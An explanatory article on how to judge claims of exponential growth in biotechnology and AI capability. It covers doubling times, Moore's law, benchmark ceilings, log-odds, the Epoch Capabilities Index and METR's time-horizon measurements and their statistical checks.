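# Exponential trends in biotechnology and AI, and how to judge claims of exponential growth

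## What a claim of exponential growth says

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period. Money grows this way at a fixed rate of interest, and so do bacteria while they have enough food and space. Since the 1960s, engineers have also applied the idea to technology. The number of components on a chip, the price of reading DNA and the computing power used to train an AI model have each risen or fallen by roughly constant percentages for years at a time. Some writers call biotechnology or AI as a whole exponential. Others reply that few trends in biotechnology are exponential and that AI's growth will soon level off. The two sides sometimes disagree about data, but quite often they disagree only about what "exponential" means.

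### Shapes of growth

In exponential growth, the amount a quantity gains in each period is proportional to its current size. Linear growth adds the same amount every period. In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so doubling times shorten. A logistic curve, which many texts call a sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling. Its inflection point, where it stops steepening and begins to flatten, is halfway up. Exponential growth follows dy/dt = ky, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 follows dy/dt = ky(1 − y). While y is small, 1 − y is nearly 1, so the two equations are nearly the same.

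In the table, every quantity starts at 1 in year 0.

| Growth | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, plus 1 a year | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential, 5% a year | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Exponential, 100% a year | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Superexponential, 100% in the first year, then 20 points more each year | 4.4 | 27.5 | 231 | 2,509 | 34,327 |
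| Logistic, ceiling 100, almost 100% in the first year | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |

After two years, the logistic quantity is 3.9 and the fast exponential one is 4, a difference too small to detect with ordinary measurement error. The word "exponential" describes the shape of growth, which is compatible with almost any speed. The quantity growing 5% a year is just as exponential as the one growing 100% a year, yet the linear quantity gets far ahead of it and stays ahead until year 94.

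Growth can accelerate without being exponential. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 rise by a larger amount at each step, but the percentage gains fall from 300% to 125% to about 78%, whereas exponential growth has the same percentage gain at every step.

Superexponential growth, in which doubling times shrink, may well describe the long history of computing. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* covers six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. Statistical tests rejected a constant percentage growth rate in all six series. They did not reject shrinking doubling times in any of them, though failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than confirming it. If that is right, computing, the standard example of exponential growth, grew faster than exponentially over a century or more.

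### Doubling time

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is how long it takes to double. Suppose the quantity starts at Q₀ and grows at a continuous rate r, so after t years it equals Q₀e^(rt). It has doubled when e^(rt) = 2. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. This doesn't depend on Q₀, so the doubling time is the same everywhere on the curve. For a falling price, the same formula gives the halving time if r is the rate of decline.

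Most people state growth as a yearly percentage, g. The equivalent continuous rate is r = ln(1 + g). At 5% a year, r is 0.0488 and the doubling time is 14.2 years. At 100% a year, r is 0.693 and the doubling time is exactly one year.

It is easy to confuse the continuous growth rate with the percentage increase over a year. *Moore's Curse*, a column by Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum, equates doubling every 18 months with growth of 46% a year. That is the continuous rate, 0.693 / 1.5. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by 59% in a year.

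### Moore's law

Most later claims of exponential growth are modeled on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, plotted the number of components on chips from 1959 to 1965 on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on such a scale represent equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points fell roughly on a line, which Moore extended by ten years. He correctly predicted that the count would double every year, from about 64 in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975, with more data, he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The often-repeated figure of 18 months came from his colleague David House and referred to the speed of chips.

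When the doubling time in that history lengthened from one year to two, growth fell from 100% a year to about 41%, so the full series is at best two exponentials end to end rather than the single straight line on the usual chart. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes the same slowdown and adds that S-shaped curves are also compatible with the record. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped improving exponentially in 2004, according to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. The number of transistors per chip kept climbing because manufacturers put several processor cores on each one.

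Moore forecast one quantity in one industry. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) generalised his forecast to the hypothesis that technologies improve exponentially with time, and tested it against five rival laws using data on 62 technologies. Popular writers often assume that the general hypothesis is true.

### Fit, forecast and speed

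Someone who calls a technology exponential may be making any of three claims, or all of them at once:

- The past data fit a constant percentage rate.
- That rate will continue.
- The change is fast.

An exponential trend can fit past data well and still give a bad forecast, as Smil's figures on travel show. The speed of intercontinental travel rose from about 35 km/h for the large ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958, an average of 5.6% a year. Another 58 years at that rate would have brought airliners to more than 22,000 km/h by 2016. Instead, the Boeing 787 cruises a few per cent faster than the 707. Growth in computer memory slowed more gradually. According to a textbook that Rieber quotes, the capacity of a new memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

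Growth at a steady percentage rate can be slow. American corn yields, for example, have risen by about 2% a year since 1950, which means a doubling in 35 years. By contrast, McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes a prediction of very fast progress by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This would be a roughly tenfold speed-up, but it does not imply that progress would then compound at a fixed percentage.

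The best-documented misunderstanding of this kind is between the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used "exponential" loosely, and Ilkka Tuomi, who used it in the strict sense. Kurzweil wrote that every aspect of information technology grows at an exponential pace, and Tuomi disputed such claims about computing. In reply, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, with one he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a thousand million. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, the two computers never existed, and he mocked the idea that progress was "flat (i.e., linear)". Rieber points out that Tuomi had not said progress was linear. Kurzweil's two computers imply more than twenty doublings in computing per dollar, which is overwhelming evidence that progress was fast but no evidence that its rate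 was constant, because curves of many shapes can pass through the same two points.

Smil's column invites the opposite confusion. He concludes that innovation outside the world of microchips "simply does not obey Moore's Law", with most gains between 1.5 and 3% a year. Readers could easily take this as proof that such progress isn't exponential. His complaint, though, is about slowness, and he makes it in constant-percentage terms. Indoor lights, for example, gave 2.6% more light per watt each year between 1881 and 2014, which compounds to about a thirtyfold gain, or five doublings. (He calculated averages over long periods, and an average can't show whether the rate was steady in between.)

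Rob Carlson drew up the charts of DNA sequencing and synthesis now known as Carlson curves. When he submitted the first paper on them in the early 2000s, one reviewer was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially"; the physicist Freeman Dyson was sceptical too. Carlson (2022) grants that the data were thin at the time. These doubts were about whether the data fit an exponential, so more data could settle them, unlike the disagreement between Kurzweil and Tuomi. Carlson is also careful about forecasting from his curves, which he calls "just data rather than a law of the universe", and he sees no reason why prices must always fall.

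Arguments about AI often move from a claim of exponential growth to a prediction that some goal is near. Lagerkvist (2023), in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, criticizes the argument that science progresses exponentially, a chatbot is nearing human level on certain tasks, and so general artificial intelligence must be imminent. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require a growth rate, evidence that the rate will last, and some measure of how far AI still has to go.

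### Four measures of AI

Anyone who fits a curve to "AI progress" has to choose something to measure, because progress is not a quantity. Four choices are very common.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually from 0 to 100%. Because the score has a ceiling, it cannot grow exponentially for long. A score of 2% can double five times, to 64%, but a sixth doubling would exceed 100%.

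The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish these tasks in minutes, and it may still fail at some tasks that people find quick. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, but METR needs longer tasks to measure longer horizons.

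The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates the score from the model's results on many benchmarks, adjusting for how hard each one is, so that it can compare models with no benchmarks in common. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a gain is meaningful in points but not as a percentage. A straight line on an ECI chart doesn't show whether ability is growing exponentially in any other unit.

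Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a count with a true zero, so percentages are meaningful, and it applies to every kind of model. Among AI models for biology, Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models (which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text) use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised models. But training compute is an input, so it does not directly measure what a model can do.

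### The two theses in dispute

One thesis is that few trends in biotechnology are exponential. According to *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*, Smil has made a broader claim in print, that talk of exponential growth in anything other than information technology is hype that is likely to fail. This claim implicitly covers biotechnology but includes no count of its trends. In *The myth of the biotech revolution*, Nightingale and Martin (2004) found that a range of outputs in medicine had failed to keep pace with research spending. Their evidence compares outputs with spending, so it doesn't show whether any given output grew at a steady percentage.

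The price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, by McCarty's figures. Sceptics accept that this fall was extraordinary, but argue that sequencing is unusual. In the same article, McCarty reports that the price of making DNA has been flat or rising since 2020, after a 200-fold fall. The number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending even fell exponentially from 1950, a trend known as Eroom's law.

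In *Abundance*, Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler argued that nearly all of medicine has turned into information technology, and that it will therefore improve exponentially. The inference is weak because, although a genome can be stored as data, researchers experimenting on human cells still have to wait for them to divide, which happens about once a day. As McCarty puts it, much of what slows biology down is biophysical rather than computational.

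The claim that few trends are exponential can mean that few are fast or that few grow at a constant percentage rate. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) puts the doubling time of biotechnology's economic impact at about seven years, or roughly 10% growth a year. If that rate is steady, the growth is exponential in the strict sense, though much slower than Moore's law. It would then be consistent with the first version of the claim but an exception to the second.

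The other thesis is that AI progress is exponential. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* bases this on several growth rates: the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months (METR's newer measurements give a shorter doubling time), the number of AI models that developers can run grows 25-fold a year, and computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow more than threefold a year. It also claims that progress would be explosive even if these trends slowed by a factor of five. The arithmetic supports this at least for the number of running models, which would still almost double every year if the continuous rate behind its 25-fold growth fell to a fifth.

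Sceptics answer that everything that looks exponential eventually meets a limit, and that AI will run short of computing power, data or new ideas. This is hard to dispute over the very long run, but it doesn't establish when growth will slow, and the early part of a logistic curve is very little help in estimating that. In the table, the logistic quantity is only 3% below the exponential one at year 2, more than four years before its inflection point.

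A better objection is that only task length measures what AI can do. The number of running models, the computing power and the efficiency of algorithms are inputs, and inputs can multiply every year while results grow more slowly, much as Nightingale and Martin found with research spending in medicine.

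## Choosing what to measure and on what scale

The unit on the vertical axis can change the shape of a trend. Some changes of unit leave exponential growth exponential. If the side of a square doubles every ten years, for example, its area doubles every five. Taking logarithms, however, turns an exponential into a straight line. The choice of unit causes little confusion over the price of sequencing a genome, which is clearly measured in dollars. AI has no agreed unit of ability, so charts of the same models can show a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped curve, depending on the measure.

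### Scores with a ceiling

Early in 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, published charts of four benchmarks, each with an exponential curve drawn through it, as evidence that AI is improving exponentially. A reply on Substack, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, points out that all four scores are percentages, so every curve must eventually pass 100%. The curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 100% by the end of 2025, and at that point Mollick's dashed line abruptly turns flat.

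The GPQA Diamond curve also fitted badly below the ceiling. The models' scores ranged from about 12% to 94%, and the curve lay above the scores of all eight of the latest models. Points should scatter on both sides of a fitted curve, so a run of misses on one side suggests the curve has the wrong shape. The reply's author judged by eye that a straight line would fit better and a logistic curve better still.

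Mollick's exponential curve for GDPval, which compares AI with human experts on samples of professional work, fitted closely, though to only five points. It had a doubling time of 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April and reach 110% by the summer. That is impossible, because the score is the percentage of the time that AI beats the experts.

The reply is right about the curves but goes too far when it treats the flattening on GPQA Diamond as evidence that AI is slowing. A model that scores 94% has only six points left to gain, however fast it improves. Lewis (2026) makes this point about nearly saturated benchmarks in general in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Either steady or slowing improvement would produce a logistic curve in the score.

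### Log-odds

Statisticians often convert a bounded score into log-odds. If p is the proportion of correct answers, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. As the score approaches 100%, the odds and log-odds rise without limit. The table shows an imaginary model whose log-odds rise by 1 each year.

| Year | Log-odds | Odds | Score | Gain in score (points) |
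| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

The score follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), with k = 1 and its inflection point t₀ in year 3. Rearranging the equation gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t₀), so the log-odds rise in a straight line and the odds grow exponentially, by 172% a year. Someone could therefore accurately describe the model as improving exponentially based on its odds, improving steadily based on its log-odds, or slowing down since year 4 based on its score.

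Log-odds are unreliable near the ends of the scale. A rise from 94% to 97% adds 0.72, about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, but on a 200-question test it is only six more correct answers, which luck or a few faulty questions could explain. The real floor and ceiling may also lie between 0 and 100%. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will score about 25%, and if 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. Its log-odds will then level off at about 2.9, a plateau caused entirely by errors in the answer key.

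### ECI points and task length

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on log-odds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, so the log-odds of the score are α(C − D). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. The ECI uses a different zero and unit size, but a trend that is linear on one scale is also linear on the other.

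The fit uses no dates. When Ho and colleagues then plotted capability against release date, the best models had advanced roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also compared capability with METR's time horizons for the same models and found this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The values below are conversions made by applying the formula to four OpenAI models, not METR's own measurements.

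| Model | Capability | Converted time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

Because C is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. A year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies it by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. (Ho and colleagues give five months in their main text and four in a note.) Progress that is linear in capability is therefore exponential when measured in minutes. For example, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in capability but only 15% of the way in minutes.

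The choice of measure also matters within METR's own data. Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed and found that each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about 6 percentage points. The share completed rises over time in fairly straight lines, with a bend in 2024, while METR's chart of the horizon shows an exponential.

The spacing of ECI points depends on an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic shape once shifted and stretched. Lewis explains that without this assumption, the data still rank the models but don't determine the distances between them. The straight line is therefore not necessarily a truer picture than the exponential.

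### What makes a good unit

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as with kilograms. A claim of exponential growth needs a ratio scale, which ECI points do not form. A benchmark score does have a true zero, but that is not enough, because the number must also have a fixed relation to whatever the reader cares about.

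Physical units give the most dependable measurements. A count of arithmetic operations or DNA bases means the same in every year and every laboratory. But a good measurement of one thing may be a poor guide to another. Lewis observes that a stopwatch measures a footballer's sprint perfectly well, but that football ability is not proportional to running speed. Prices are useful because people base decisions on them, but they also change for reasons other than technical improvement, such as inflation, competition and subsidies.

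Most benchmark scores have less meaningful units than either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, which then had 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems, and the score is the same in both cases. The post recommends using such benchmarks to rank models and record milestones, but not interpreting their slopes. It objects less to METR's time horizon, whose unit has a meaning outside the test.

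Human time also puts very different kinds of task on a common scale, as Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* But the measurement depends on whose time is used. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), includes a small comparison on METR's own code, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to deal with the same issues. The AI models' success rates matched the contractors' times better, which suggests that a time horizon reflects how long tasks take a skilled newcomer rather than an experienced employee.

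That ratio varied between tasks in METR's comparison. The maintainers took 5 minutes on one issue and 20 on another, four times as long. The contractors took 81 and 113 minutes on the same two issues, a difference of only 1.4 times (and the 113-minute attempt earned just a quarter of the marks). If the ratio were the same for every task, switching from one group's times to the other's would move the whole curve up or down without changing its doubling time. METR had both times for only four issues, which is far too few to estimate a correction but enough to show that growth in "human time" could depend on which humans were timed.

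### Nguyen and Fithian's conversion from time to difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers an AI's log-odds of success by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the assumed straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all the AIs, that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for an AI. As tasks got longer, the curve could rise or stay flat, but not fall.

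They fitted two versions. In Model 1, the curve determines difficulty completely. Model 2 uses item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Model 2 lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and lets similar tasks share part of that difference. It also accounts for the tendency of one AI's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. All the attempts agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

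Nguyen and Fithian compared the models with METR's approach by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four of them and predicting results in the fifth. Their baseline was a variant of METR's formula that METR staff had already found to predict better than the original. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the margin of error was too wide to establish any improvement.

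The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. This makes raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart. Part of the explanation may be that the human times reflect a good deal besides difficulty. METR's recordings of its human test takers show that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

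Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking whether a time horizon means what readers think it means. One shows each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans. If difficulty rises steeply relative to the scatter of the points, human time predicts difficulty well. It does for METR's software tasks as a whole, but not within the flat stretch.

The other plot shows the probability of success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for successive AIs by release date. Wide gaps between the curves mean that length matters. The curves for 4 and 15 minutes nearly overlap, so an AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better, on tasks of any length, than one with a 4-minute horizon. Such checks matter more outside software. For example, METR found little connection between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AIs succeed at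 them.

The study explicitly does not dispute the exponential trend, and none of its models uses release dates. Its curves nearly match the baseline for the strongest AIs, so the correction mostly affects the generation around GPT-4. The study also assumes that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound, although 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate.

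Model 2 gives each AI an ability score that makes no reference to minutes. After shifting and stretching these scores to fit, Nguyen and Fithian found that they matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a very good chart of ability on METR's tasks, even though its axis is labelled in minutes.

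### "N times more capable"

Writers often infer from a longer horizon that AI is proportionally more capable. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, start from a seven-month doubling time for the horizon at 80% success. They infer that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct for the horizon, since doubling every seven months multiplies it by 3.3 in a year and by about 1,250 in six. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but even if it did, it would be doubtful to infer a proportional gain in capability from a longer horizon.

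On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in time horizon adds ln(1,000)/3.69, or 1.87, to capability. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05. If the 80% horizon grows in proportion to the 50% one, "1,000 times as capable" and "fewer than two more steps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5" describe the same progress. That progress may still be enormous, but few readers would guess that the two descriptions are equivalent.

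Lewis tests the inference on two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the 50% horizon, this update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. If it were proportional to the 80% horizon, the update would have added 40% as much as all previous progress, which is less absurd but still hard to believe.

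He suggests that the exponential may come from how people work rather than from AI, because the time a person needs to solve a problem grows exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student may finish in an hour what would take an outsider weeks of study, but nobody infers that the student is hundreds of times as capable. If task times generally behave this way, steady gains in ability will appear as exponential gains in task length for both people and AIs.

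The inference is reasonable if read as a claim about economic value. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so being able to do jobs twice as long could be worth roughly twice as much, and Lewis allows that this is not a crazy proposal. But the claim would need evidence about wages, error rates and the cost of checking the work. Without that evidence, a tenfold increase in the horizon does not establish a tenfold increase in value.

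### The infinite-horizon argument

Some researchers expect the time horizon to grow faster than any exponential because of how it is defined. Kwa and colleagues give the argument in an appendix. Suppose someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that succeeds at least half the time at every task human experts can do, however long. Its success rate never falls below 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown superexponentially at some point before then.

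One objection is that long tasks offer more opportunities for error. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that if an AI has any fixed chance of making an unrecoverable mistake per hour of task length, its success rate must fall towards zero as tasks lengthen. If that chance is 1%, the 50% horizon is 69 hours. Cutting it to 0.1% extends the horizon to 693 hours, and only a chance of exactly zero makes the horizon infinite. If an AI became exponentially more reliable, its horizon would grow exponentially, but no faster. The post distinguishes a task's length from its difficulty, because greater skill may remove difficulty as an obstacle, but a long task still has many steps.

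The two sides disagree about whether tasks keep getting harder for an AI indefinitely as they get longer. Where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. If the curve became permanently flat beyond, say, tasks of one month, a finite gain in ability would make the horizon infinite. If it kept rising, every further doubling of the horizon would need more ability. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, so the existing data can't show which is true.

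Human completion time also becomes a doubtful measure for very long tasks, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. Most experts who take on a ten-year problem may never solve it. An AI that solved half of such problems would have a horizon of only ten years, but it might be better than nearly every expert. AI could therefore overtake people at a finite horizon, and the definition would not force the curve to bend upwards.

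Even if the argument is sound, it gives no date and does not imply that the points measured so far bend upwards. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit of METR's measured horizons. In the discussion under METR's announcement of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a member of the research team said the paper contains no superexponential forecast because any such forecast would depend heavily on prior assumptions. Those assumptions have large effects. A forecasting model from the AI Futures group has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing this parameter from 0.92 (slightly easier each time) to 1 (no change) moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from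 July 2034 to after 2045.

### Questions to ask of any chart

A chart of results can also reflect inputs such as money and computing power. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, another of Mollick's four benchmarks, the leading entry was GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, which cost $8.08 per attempt, while the lower-scoring GPT-5.1 at a medium setting cost $0.28. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that better scores come more from higher spending than from more efficient models. Spending can't be the whole explanation, since the older o1 cost more than GPT-5.1, at $0.83 per attempt, but scored lower. A chart of scores at a fixed cost per attempt would separate the effect of spending from that of efficiency.

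A chart measured in money should state whether it shows the price buyers pay or the cost to the producer, and whether the figures are adjusted for inflation. A price war can lower prices without any technical progress, and a firm without competitors can keep its price up while its costs fall, as may be the case with synthetic DNA.

A trend may describe the best case rather than the typical one. METR and Epoch AI draw their main trends through the best models at each date, not the average model in use. The test tasks may also be more favourable to the models than real work is. Kwa and colleagues rated most of their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources, and the average score was 3.2 out of 16. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points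 lower than expected from the task's length. Improvement over time was similar on the messier and cleaner tasks, though, so the choice of tasks may affect the level of the curve more than its slope.

Finally, a trend can steepen because the models did not all take the same test. METR added a set of very short tasks so that it could measure models as old as GPT-2. Lewis points out that METR's trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered these tasks and their scores start to depend mainly on the longer ones. The ECI also steepens in 2024, when many new benchmarks appeared, and by his estimate the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. A sharper test turns the same improvement into a larger rise in score. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration in 2024 would look much the same. Researchers could check his explanation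 by redrawing both trends with only the tasks and benchmarks that distinguish between models both before and after the bend.

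## Testing whether the curve is exponential

Once an analyst has settled on a quantity and a unit, a test for exponential growth takes five steps:

1. Plot the data on a logarithmic scale and check whether the points follow a straight line.
2. Fit the first and second halves separately and compare the doubling times.
3. Count the doublings that the data cover.
4. Fit rival curves, including one that flattens and one that steepens.
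5. Compare the curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit.

METR's time horizons are a good worked example because several analysts have fitted competing curves to them, and results from newer models have since tested some of those curves.

### Straight lines and separate halves

On an ordinary scale, almost any fast-growing series looks like a flat line that suddenly shoots upwards, and the newest few points take up most of the chart. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, which bends down if the growth rate falls and up if growth is superexponential. The usual way to fit an exponential is to regress the natural logarithm of the quantity on the date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

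On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two also counts the same at 3 minutes as at 3 hours. This suits METR's data, because the margins of error are roughly proportional to the horizons. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of tasks. One version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 7.5, and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. Both intervals extend about a factor of two either way.

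A single line can fit a whole series fairly well and still hide a change in growth rate, as the usual chart of Moore's law does. Fitting each half separately reveals the change. METR's full series, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of 196 days, but the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Because these periods overlap, their doubling times differ less than those of separate periods would. *METR Time Horizons* compares separate periods and estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year now, equivalent to doubling times of about 7.6 and 3.6 months. The series therefore looks more like two successive exponentials, or one superexponential curve, than a single exponential.

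The analyst should choose the dividing date before looking at the data. Anyone who searches for the date that gives the largest difference between the two periods will nearly always find some difference, even in an exponential series with random errors.

Comparing the two halves also requires that the measurement stayed the same. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates use mostly the same models. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

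Errors in the method can also distort a trend. METR's March note on its modelling choices (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making the trend steeper. Fixing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR also warns that the lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut is half a doubling, which matters little over the whole series but quite a lot over the last two or three doublings.

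### Counting doublings

Many curves look alike over a short range. For example, an exponential curve drawn through two points of a quadratic stays close to it if the quantity doubles only once between them. Halfway between the points, the quadratic is only 3% higher than the exponential. With four doublings it is 56% higher, and with ten it is 8.5 times as high. A series that covers one or two doublings is therefore almost no evidence of exponential growth, however many points it contains.

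Comparing the two halves of the data is also less reliable when the data cover few doublings. If each measurement has a typical error of 30%, the growth between two measurements is uncertain by about 0.6 of a doubling. The estimated doubling time is then uncertain by about 30% if the measurements are two doublings apart, and by about 10% if they are six doublings apart. More points in between improve the estimate, provided their errors are independent. With only four doublings in total, each half has two, so the doubling time could differ by a third between the halves purely by chance.

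On METR's enlarged task set, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in just under three years. That is enough to rule out linear growth in minutes, but a change in the growth rate is harder to establish because far fewer doublings fall on either side of a suspected bend.

### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

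The hardest rival to rule out is a logistic curve that has not yet flattened. With a ceiling K, an early growth rate r and an inflection point at time t₀, its equation is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀)))

Now let s = y/K, the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached. From the first equation, 1 − s equals exactly the right-hand side of the second, so

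y = E(1 − s)

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction s of its ceiling lies below the exponential it began as by exactly the same fraction. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below, and at 20% it is 20% below. Its percentage growth rate has also fallen by that fraction, from an initial r to r(1 − s).

Solving for t₀ − t gives the time left before the inflection point as ln((1 − s)/s)/r, or log₂((1 − s)/s) early doubling times.

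| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time, relative to the early one | Early doubling times left before the inflection point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 |

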